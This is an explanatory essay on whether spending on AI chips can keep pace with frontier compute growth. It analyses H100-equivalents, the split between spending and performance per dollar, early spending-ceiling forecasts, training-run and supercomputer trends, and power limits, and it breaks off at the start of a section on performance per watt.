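# Can spending on AI chips keep pace with the growth of frontier compute, and when might better chips matter more than more chips?

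## How growth in AI computing power is measured and divided

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best known. Companies run thousands of these chips in data centers to train models and then serve them to users. The computing power the chips provide is usually called compute. Compute means operations per second when it describes a chip or a data center, and the total number of operations when it describes a training run, the long calculation that produces a model.

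The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Some of that growth comes from companies buying more chips and some from the chips getting better. Purchases can keep growing only while companies are able and willing to spend more and factories can make more chips. Better chips depend on engineers continuing to find improvements. How long the growth can last therefore depends on how much each source contributes, and estimates of that vary a good deal with the accounting method.

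### Chips, H100-equivalents and the installed stock

Counting chips is a poor way to measure compute because AI chips differ so much in speed. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the H20, a version Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, is about 15% as fast as the H100, and that the newer B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, which makes one B200 about as fast as 17 H20s.

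Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. "Dense" means that the count excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Google's TPU v7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

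"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the digits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, so the relative speed of two chips can differ at 4, 8 or 16 bits. Peak speed on a specification sheet is also only a proxy for useful work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) reports that 8-bit compute grew 2.6× in a year, while the capacity to run models as agents on long tasks grew 4.6×. H100-equivalents therefore probably understate how much the hardware has improved for running agents.

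Yearly additions are the compute of the chips sold in a year, while the installed stock is the total compute of all chips sold and still in use. Cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The stock tripled during 2025, while additions grew 2.7×.

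Those figures imply additions of roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If companies kept adding that much each year, the stock would grow by two thirds in the first year, 40% in the second and a little under 30% in the third. If instead spending stayed flat but each dollar bought 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, the stock would roughly double in the first year, and its growth would then slow gradually towards 1.49× a year. A ceiling on spending therefore affects additions at once but can take years to show up fully in the stock.

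Neither example subtracts worn-out chips, and Epoch AI's totals don't either. This makes little difference while each year's sales are much larger than those of a few years before. It would start to matter if purchases flattened, because Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years.

### Three ways to divide the same growth

The simplest method splits computing power into the number of chips times the performance per chip. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the compute in those shipments doubled. Dividing 2 by 1.65 gives 1.21, so the average TPU in the later batch was about 21% faster, and most of the growth came from shipping more chips.

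This division requires a consistent definition of a chip, which the industry lacks. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, puts two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in each package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was counting dies when he announced that 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped by October 2025. Epoch AI records the same shipments as 3 million chips. Total compute is the same either way, but counting dies doubles the apparent number of Blackwell chips and halves the apparent performance of each, just as buyers move from the single-die H100 to Blackwell.

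A second division multiplies spending by performance per dollar. It comes from the first by bringing in the price of a chip, which cancels out of the total:

- compute added = chips × performance per chip
- compute added = (chips × price per chip) × (performance per chip ÷ price per chip)

If the price per chip never changed, spending would grow exactly as fast as the number of chips, performance per dollar exactly as fast as performance per chip, and the two divisions would agree. When the price rises, part of what looked like hardware improvement moves over to the spending side. Epoch AI's sales table has an H100 at $25,000, a B200 at $37,000 and the later B300 at $43,000, with the B300 no faster than the B200 in 8-bit arithmetic. Take a company that bought 1,000 H100s last year and buys 1,000 of a newer chip this year:

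| | Moving to the B200 | Moving to the B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute bought | 2.53× | 2.53× |
| Growth in number of chips | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Growth in performance per chip | 2.53× | 2.53× |
| Growth in spending | 1.48× | 1.72× |
| Growth in performance per dollar | 1.71× | 1.47× |

Measured by chip count, better hardware accounted for all of the growth in both columns. Measured in dollars, it accounted for most of the growth for the B200 buyer but less than half for the B300 buyer. The dollar comparison also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's price-performance series multiplies operations by bit width, so it includes the B300's speed in formats other than 8-bit. On that measure, the B300 delivers clearly more performance per dollar than the B200.

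The gap between the two divisions becomes very wide over longer periods. Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold in large server systems, costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of Nvidia's P100, after adjusting for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI. Under the chip division, that whole 200-fold gain is hardware progress, while under the dollar division about 37-fold is hardware progress and the remaining factor of 5.5 is higher spending per chip.

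Dollars are the natural unit for judging whether budgets can keep up, but they don't measure all chips on the same basis. Nvidia's price includes a large profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centers and pay manufacturing partners to produce them, so Epoch AI values those chips near procurement cost, which makes their performance per dollar look better relative to Nvidia's. Average performance per dollar can therefore rise without any chip becoming faster, either because Nvidia cuts its prices or because a larger share of spending goes to Google's TPUs. "Spending" here covers only accelerators. Capital expenditure (capex), the money companies put into long-lived assets, also includes servers, networks and buildings, which add a great deal to the cost.

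The third division drops prices and starts from the factory. For a single developer:

- developer's compute = chip area produced × performance per unit of area × developer's share of the chips

Chip area is the total area of finished silicon, in square millimeters, that the world's factories produce for AI. (For a training run, the length of the run is also a factor.) The area division is useful when chips are scarce. If factories are running at full capacity and buyers bid prices up by 20%, spending grows 1.2× and performance per dollar falls to 0.83 of its old level in the dollar division, while the area division stays the same because nobody has received any extra compute. Some forecasters prefer the area division for that reason, since it ties growth to how fast companies can build factories.

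It also separates the growth of one developer from the growth of the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total AI compute tripled. At those rates, a developer's share of the total grows by a third each year. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the developer must eventually stop growing faster than the industry, even if chip production and design keep advancing at the same pace.

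### Shares of growth

Growth in compute is the product of growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar, so dividing it between them requires a rule. Percentages don't work well because they don't add up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current estimates, lists growth of 2.5× a year in new compute and 1.49× a year in performance per dollar, which implies that spending on accelerators grew about 1.68× a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). In percentages, compute rose by 150%, spending by 68% and performance per dollar by 49%. The last two add up to 117%, and the remaining 33 percentage points can't be assigned to either factor alone because they come from the additional dollars also buying better chips.

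Logarithms remove the difficulty by turning multiplication into addition:

- a factor's share of growth = log(growth of that factor) ÷ log(total growth)

The natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.399, and that of 2.5 is 0.916. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.44, so better hardware supplied about 44% of the growth and higher spending the other 56%. Logarithms of any base give the same result. Epoch AI uses this method to divide the growth of training runs among more chips, faster chips and longer runs.

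A factor's share of growth equals the doubling time of the total divided by the doubling time of the factor. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their acquisition costs every 13 months. Nine divided by 13 is 0.69, so rising costs accounted for about 69% of the growth in performance.

The 44% is uncertain, partly because it compares growth rates that are measured differently. The 2.5× figure counts 8-bit operations since 2024, while the 1.49× figure weights operations by bit width and runs from 2023 to the end of 2025, in inflation-adjusted dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, performance per dollar grew 1.45× a year, and hardware's share drops to about 41%. Statistical uncertainty has a larger effect. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is 1.36× to 1.66× a year, which puts hardware's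 share between 34% and 55% if total growth is held at 2.5×.

### The crossover and the two routes to it

The crossover is the point at which hardware improvement starts to contribute more than half of the growth in computing power. If spending grows by a factor of s each year and performance per dollar grows by a factor of p, total growth is s × p, and hardware's share is log p ÷ (log s + log p). As long as both are growing, this share is above one half exactly when p is larger than s, meaning that spending is growing more slowly than performance per dollar.

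p has to exceed the square root of total growth. With additions growing 2.5× a year, the threshold is about 1.58×. The central estimate of 1.49× is below this, but the upper part of the confidence interval is above it. The crossover in dollars may be closer than the headline share suggests.

The same rule applies when compute growth is split into the number of chips and performance per chip, which replace spending and performance per dollar. The crossover date can differ between the two splits. When the price per chip is rising, performance per chip grows faster than performance per dollar, and the number of chips grows more slowly than spending, so better hardware becomes the larger source of growth earlier when measured by chip count than by dollars.

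Either s can fall below p or p can rise above s. Starting from the present rates, with invented numbers for the alternatives:

| | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in yearly additions | Hardware's share | Additions after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 1.68× | 1.49× | 2.5× | 44% | 98× |
| Slower buying | 1.2× | 1.49× | 1.79× | 69% | 18× |
| Flat spending | 1.0× | 1.49× | 1.49× | 100% | 7× |
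| Faster hardware | 1.68× | 2.0× | 3.36× | 57% | about 430× |

Hardware's share of compute growth rises when purchases grow more slowly, even if chips keep improving at the same rate. If spending fell, hardware's share under the formula would exceed 100%, because better chips would be offsetting the lost purchases as well as supplying all the remaining growth.

Relying on faster hardware would be much harder. Performance per dollar would have to double every year, instead of roughly every 1.7 years as it does now, while budgets kept growing by two thirds annually. Epoch AI's series did reach about that pace for a while as Blackwell chips came to account for most spending, but one change of chip generation does not establish a sustained trend.

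Only this second route keeps total growth high. After five years, additions of computing power would be about 430 times their starting level, compared with 18 times under slower buying, even though hardware accounts for a larger share of growth in the slower case.

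## Early predictions that spending would reach a ceiling, 2018 to 2022

The first attempts to predict when AI spending would reach a ceiling all extrapolated from the same measurement. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many operations were used to train well-known AI systems, from the image-recognition network AlexNet (2012) to AlphaGo Zero (2017), a Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind. Over that period, the number of operations in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. The paper originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, according to wording preserved by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts. Both figures mean growth of more than tenfold a year.

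OpenAI credited part of the growth in compute to chips that did more operations for the same price. The larger part came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for less than a week, while the large runs of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 cards.

OpenAI gave no date for the end of the trend. It believed that the hardware behind the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, compared this with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. They were far away in dollars, but if compute grew tenfold a year and its price stayed constant, spending would rise 200,000-fold, from $5 million to $1 trillion, in little more than five years.

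### Carey's two ceilings

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how soon the trend would become unaffordable. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run, at roughly $10 million, and chose two spending ceilings. A large technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Carey assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every four to 12 years, taking the faster rate from the long-run record and the slower one from more recent data.

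The calculation is easiest in factors of ten:

1. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years, which is 1.03 factors of ten a year.
2. Falling prices offset between 0.08 and 0.25 factors of ten a year (one twelfth and one quarter).
3. The cost of the largest experiment therefore grows by 0.78 to 0.95 factors of ten a year, or about 6× to 9×.
4. From $10 million to $20 billion is 3.3 factors of ten, which takes 3.5 to 4.2 years. From $10 million to $200 billion is 4.3 factors, which takes 4.5 to 5.5 years.

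Carey's published ranges are slightly later, at 3.5 to 4.5 years for a company and five to six years for the government. The footnotes mistakenly use 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, instead of 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year, which adds three to six months. Counted from July 2018, the published ranges put the corporate limit between early 2022 and early 2023 and the government's between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

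Better hardware accounts for only 8% to 24% of the growth in this calculation, so most of the growth depends on spending. Carey also tried a case in which specialized chips made computing 1,000 times cheaper than the price trend implied. This extended the trend by three to four years, which is why Carey's overall estimate of how long it can last is "3.5-10 years". This is the only case in these early forecasts where much faster hardware improvement keeps growth going. The others concern a crossover that happens because chip buying slows down.

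### Lohn and Musser's megaprojects

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with the 3.4-month doubling time. They measured training runs in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second, and it cost about $450 at Google's advertised cloud prices. Under the OpenAI trend, a model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of more than $450 million.

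Lohn and Musser used the costs of large public projects as possible ceilings on spending. If computing prices stayed constant, the largest training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US laser-fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), by October 2022, and as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. In October 2024 it would pass the cost of a year of the Apollo program, which they put at 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion. Reaching that amount from $450 million takes ten doublings, an increase of about 1,000 times, over 34 months. In June 2026 a single run would cost more than annual US GDP.

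The Apollo figure looks about four times too high. Carey puts NASA's whole budget at its peak at $4.5 billion in an economy of $815 billion, which is about 0.55% of GDP. Correcting the figure would bring the date forward by only two doublings, or seven months, because the choice of ceiling has little effect when costs rise more than tenfold a year.

Falling hardware prices would not delay the ceiling much either. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of a training run would reach US GDP in November 2026 instead of June, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser thought the slower rate more realistic. They calculated that Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 delivered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than its V100 of 2017. Most of the recent gains had come from using fewer bits per number, and they expected that method to reach its practical limits quickly.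 Chip designers have since reduced the number of bits further, to 8 and 4.

CSET's *AI and Compute* also identified a limit set by chip supply. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million accelerators reached data centers each year. On the OpenAI trend, a single model would need three years' worth of these accelerators, all running continuously, by December 2025. Ten times as many chips would delay this by a year. Lohn and Musser acknowledged that the 35 million figure was probably too high. They had assumed that data centers' share of Nvidia's chips equaled their share of its revenue, but data center chips cost much more than gaming chips.

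Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. After that, they expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and more efficient hardware than on huge increases in compute.

### The trend broke early

Growth in training compute had already slowed by the time Lohn and Musser wrote. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute of the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser also saw signs of the slowdown. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, compared with the 20,000 expected from the trend.

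In May 2024, Epoch AI re-estimated the growth of training compute using about three times as many models as in its 2022 analysis, and settled on 4–5× a year. For models among the ten largest at their release, it found growth of 5.3× a year since 2010, slowing to about 4.2× after 2018. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4–5× a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest model of March 2023, which fits the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released by OpenAI that month. The 2018 trend would have required some 80 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, costing about $9 billion at 2021 cloud prices. According to *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), OpenAI put GPT-4's actual cost at $100 million.

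Two things probably made the 2018 estimate too high. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to simulate games for training data. Epoch AI treats it and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as outliers, because including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The series also began when researchers were using far less hardware than they could easily have obtained. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that growth was fast while researchers began using the hardware already available to them, and slowed once bigger runs required large dedicated clusters.

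The forecasters were right that compute could not keep growing more than tenfold a year. The trend ended before the dates Carey had given as upper bounds. But the largest runs still cost only millions of dollars when it ended, so the slowdown of 2018 to 2021 is not evidence that budgets had reached a limit.

### Growth rates, willingness to pay and revenue

The predicted dates depend on the assumed growth rate. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated from 45 leading models that the cost of electricity and hardware depreciation for final training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Replacing Carey's 6× to 9× with this rate moves the $20 billion experiment from around 2022 to 2027, and the $200 billion one to late 2029.

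Even those dates look early, because AlphaGo Zero was an unusually expensive starting point. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database, still put the most expensive single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. That figure is rough, because developers now disclose little about their largest models, but it is far below $20 billion.

A developer's total compute budget can be far larger than the cost of its final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Developers also need compute to serve their users, and one cluster can be used for many runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware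 cost of Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, at $7 billion. Epoch AI also cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that put the company's planned compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026.

| Ceiling for one training run or experiment | Amount | Date implied | Broader spending that has passed it |
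|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility (Lohn and Musser) | $3.5 billion | October 2022 | Colossus hardware, March 2025: $7 billion |
| Search for the Higgs boson (Lohn and Musser) | $13.25 billion | May 2023 | OpenAI's compute, 2026 plan: $50 billion |
| Large company's research budget (Carey) | $20 billion | Early 2022 to early 2023 | OpenAI's compute, 2026 plan: $50 billion |
| 1% of US GDP (Carey) | $200 billion | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | Four companies' capex, third quarter of 2026: over $210 billion |
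| A year of Apollo (Lohn and Musser) | $450 billion | October 2024 | Four companies' capex, first three quarters of 2026: over $515 billion |
| US GDP (Lohn and Musser) | One year's output | June 2026 | None |

The last column shows that the ceilings were poor guides to what companies would spend on AI computing as a whole. It doesn't refute the forecasts, because they were about single runs or experiments and because capital spending pays for much besides AI chips. Carey's corporate limit was based on 2017 research budgets, but most of the later money was capital spending. The same four companies' capital spending rose from $31 billion to $359 billion in about a decade, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

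Lohn again underestimated how much companies would spend in December 2023, at the end of a year in which sales of AI computing power rose sixfold. He noted that the gaps between OpenAI's main models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. He also calculated that increasing a training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the success rate on a set of programming problems only from about 65% to 75%, and that a $1 billion model would reach about 80%. He argued that such diminishing returns were probably already slowing the growth of the largest models.

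These analyses did not account for revenue. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the search for the Higgs boson had no customers, so governments had to decide how much each was worth. AI developers sell access to their models and can use the income, and investors' expectations of more, to buy further chips. OpenAI's 2018 post came closest to considering this when it made further growth depend on "sufficient economic incentive" and pointed out that companies already used large numbers of chips to run finished models. Neither Carey nor Lohn and Musser included sales in their calculations. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue has since reached an annual rate of over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

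### Less room below the ceiling

The early forecasters predicted a spending limit when AI was still a negligible expense. Carey's $10 million experiment cost about one two-millionth of US GDP, so companies could raise their spending a thousandfold without straining the economy. The forecasters' misses are therefore not a good reason to ignore forecasts of a limit.

*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Some of that investment is unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide AI capital expenditure would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP. If that spending grew by 70% a year, roughly the recent pace at the largest cloud companies,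 it would equal 10% of today's US GDP in a little over two years and all of it in under seven. Spending growth has to slow before then unless AI greatly accelerates the economy, an exception that both Carey and Epoch AI make.

Predicting when the slowdown will come is harder than it was in 2018, because the predicted date now depends heavily on the assumed spending ceiling. Setting the ceiling ten times too low makes the date about a year too early on Lohn and Musser's trend, but more than four years too early if spending on accelerators keeps growing 1.68× a year.

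Hardware improvement also matters more now than it did in those calculations. On the 2018 trend, the cost of the largest training run would rise tenfold in 11 months if chips never improved, and in 13 months if compute per dollar doubled every two years. To keep the computing power they add each year growing 2.5× annually, companies would now have to raise spending tenfold in two and a half years if performance per dollar stopped improving, and in almost four and a half years if it kept improving at the present 49% a year.

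## Training runs and the largest AI supercomputers, 2018 to 2026

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2× a year since 2018, as developers have used more chips, faster chips and longer runs. Epoch AI measured these three factors for models that were among the ten largest when released. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to estimate the uncertainty.

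| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |

Developers got almost three quarters of the growth by using more chips and running them for longer. Better chips contributed the least.

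The three rates multiply to 3.65× a year, which is less than the 4.17× that Epoch AI found by fitting training compute directly. The two differ because many models lack one or more of the three figures. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.27× a year.

The shares change somewhat with the choice of models and dates. Counting only the five largest models instead of the ten largest raises the share of growth due to the number of chips to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth of performance per chip to 1.6× a year, which would lift its share to about a third if the other two rates stayed the same. Epoch AI left out utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, because only 22 models had usable figures. In those figures, utilization grew about 1.1× a year, which would account for 7% of the growth.

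Excluding the length of the run, the computing power behind each training run grew 2.38× a year. More chips accounted for 60% of that growth and better chips for 40%. Even the 90th percentile for growth in performance per chip is slightly below the 10th percentile for growth in the number of chips. On this measure, better chips had not overtaken more chips as the larger source of growth.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

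If training runs grew 1.53× longer each year, a 90-day run would become a two-year run within five years. By the time it finished, competitors could have trained a better model on newer chips with newer methods.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turned this argument into a formula. A developer with a fixed budget wants the most compute by a given deadline. Starting later buys better hardware for the same money but leaves less time to run it. If compute per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the number of operations in a run of length L that ends on the deadline is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g.

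With hardware improving at an estimated rate of 0.28, the best length for a training run was 3.6 years. Runs that start later also benefit from better algorithms, and including algorithmic progress at a rate of 0.54 cut the best length to 1.2 years.

Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar grows 1.35× a year and that better algorithms have the same effect as tripling compute each year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.30 and 1.10, so the limit on run length is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The longest runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

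Faster chip progress would lower the limit. If performance per dollar doubled every year, the formula would give a limit of 6.7 months, so developers would trade some running time for better hardware.

Developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a research program that paired students with Epoch AI staff, checked the model against 95 training runs. The average run used a GPU released two and a half years earlier, which meant giving up roughly half the compute per dollar. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, an open-source AI group, said hardware progress was too unpredictable to plan around. Most of the upper limits on run length are still plausible, according to the post, because the longest run in the data lasted six months.

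In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh a model's improvement during training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing it late. He still expected training runs to be limited to about a year. Competition gives developers a reason to stop even earlier, so the objection casts much more doubt on whether the formula describes how developers behave than on whether there is a limit.

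Once runs stop getting longer, developers either accept slower growth or find the missing 1.53× a year elsewhere:

| | Growth in chips per run | Growth in performance per chip | Growth in training compute | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2018, with longer runs | 1.69× | 1.41× | 3.65× | 27% |
| Constant length, no other change | 1.69× | 1.41× | 2.38× | 40% |
| Constant length, more chips make up for it | 2.59× | 1.41× | 3.65× | 27% |
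| Constant length, better chips make up for it | 1.69× | 2.16× | 3.65× | 59% |

In the last row, performance per chip would have to more than double every year. Developers are more likely to use more chips instead, and for a while they could do that with chips they already own. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company-owned supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest final training runs needed. If training runs used 1.53× as much of that capacity each year, they would reach the limit in about five and a half years, and sooner in practice, because companies also need the machines for experiments and for serving users.

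Developers can also spread a run over several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth in the computing power behind frontier runs at 2.4× a year, against 2.3× for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. Because these rates are nearly equal, if runs stopped getting longer, developers would have to make up for it by using a larger share of the stock each year, which can't go on indefinitely, or by getting the whole industry to buy chips faster.

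### More chips and better chips in the largest machines

Pilz and colleagues studied supercomputers instead of training runs, so run length doesn't affect their growth rates. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, each on a single campus and with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they started operating.

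The performance of the largest AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year, so measured by chip count, better chips already accounted for half of the growth.

Measured by cost instead of chip count, better hardware supplied only about 30% of the growth in performance. Performance grew 2.5× a year and hardware costs, in inflation-adjusted dollars, grew 1.9×, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3× a year (2.5 ÷ 1.9). The number of chips grew 1.6× a year, so the cost per chip rose about 1.2× a year (1.9 ÷ 1.6).

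Part of the improvement per chip came from buying better chips within each generation. Across AI chips in general, 16-bit performance improved only 1.38× a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to the owners of leading supercomputers mostly choosing leading chips, which also cost more.

The leading AI supercomputer cost about five times as much per chip in March 2025 as in 2019, including servers and networking. Summit, the US government supercomputer that led in 2019, had 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million. Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of $7 billion. Each of its chips was about eight times as fast as one of Summit's, so performance per dollar was only about 1.6 times as high. Six years of improvement at 1.3× a year would have made it roughly five times as high. Public buyers often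 get larger discounts, which may explain some of the gap.

The dataset also covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost. They found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend. Including them would probably lower the estimated growth in chip numbers, which would make better chips look more important.

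### Testing the forecast for 2026

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030. By then the leading supercomputer would have 2 million chips and need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts (GW) of power. Its performance would be about 100 times that of Colossus, with ten times as many chips, each ten times as fast.

For June 2026, the same extrapolation gives 500,000 H100-equivalents from 300,000 chips, with hardware costing $14 billion and a power demand of 600 megawatts (MW). Two sites are good tests of this extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis, which used Nvidia's Blackwell chips and became the largest AI data center by compute in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers an Indiana site that Amazon filled with its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

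The estimates need some conversion first:

- **H100-equivalents:** The forecast compares chips in 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI compares them in 8-bit. This makes little difference here, because these chips, like the H100, run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.
- **Cost:** The forecast leaves out buildings, while Epoch AI includes them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion per GW of computing equipment, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction and land.
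- **Power:** The forecast covers the whole facility. Epoch AI's main figure is IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. By its default assumptions, cooling and other overheads add 20% at Amazon's sites and 40% at SpaceXAI's.

| June 2026 | Forecast | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1,112,000 | 686,000 |
| Number of chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | Roughly 1.1 million |
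| Hardware cost | $14 billion | About $24 billion | About $24 billion |
| Cost with buildings | About $20 billion | $35.8 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Facility power | 600 MW | About 1,300 MW | About 1,100 MW |

Colossus 2 had more than twice the forecast compute and power, and its hardware cost about 1.7 times as much as forecast. It was close to the June 2027 forecast of 1 million H100-equivalents, $25 billion and 1 GW. Epoch AI expects its compute estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the gap.

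Colossus 2 had 2.2 times as many chips as the first Colossus had in early 2025, and each chip was about 2.5 times as fast. Better chips therefore contributed slightly more to the growth in computing power (54%) than additional chips did, though this reflects a single change of generation, from Hopper chips such as the H100 to Blackwell.

Measured in dollars, higher spending still accounted for most of the growth, nearly three quarters, because hardware cost rose about 3.5-fold while performance per dollar rose about 1.6-fold. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI estimates a site's cost from its power, while Pilz and colleagues generally used chip numbers and prices when owners had not reported a cost.

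New Carlisle grew differently, by using many slower chips. In October 2025, when Epoch AI put the site at 300,000 H100-equivalents, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. The site's compute in June 2026 implies more than a million chips, each much slower than an H100. By then, its hardware had cost as much as that of Colossus 2 and included far more chips, but it provided about 40% less compute and used more IT power per unit of compute.

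Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024. The estimate rests on only ten observations, and it ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× when Epoch AI varied the capacities and opening dates to reflect their uncertainty. That range includes the earlier trend of 2.5×, so the recent acceleration may be partly noise, but the size of the largest sites in 2026 does not suggest a slowdown.

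According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power by late November 2026. Projections from June 2026 showed two sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, passing 3 million H100-equivalents between November 2027 and January 2028. Pilz and colleagues had expected the leading machine to reach that size in June 2028.

### Power as a limit

Pilz and colleagues expected power to stop the trend before money or chip supply did. They calculated that a machine with 2 million chips would need between 1% and 27% of the chips produced in 2030. Its hardware would cost $200 billion and its facility about $90 billion, which was comparable to spending plans that companies had already announced, such as the $500 billion Stargate project for OpenAI. But the machine would also need 9 GW at a single site, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no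 industrial site had ever drawn that much. In early 2025, there were no public reports of an existing data center campus above 1 GW.

Power gives another way to divide growth:

- compute = power × performance per watt

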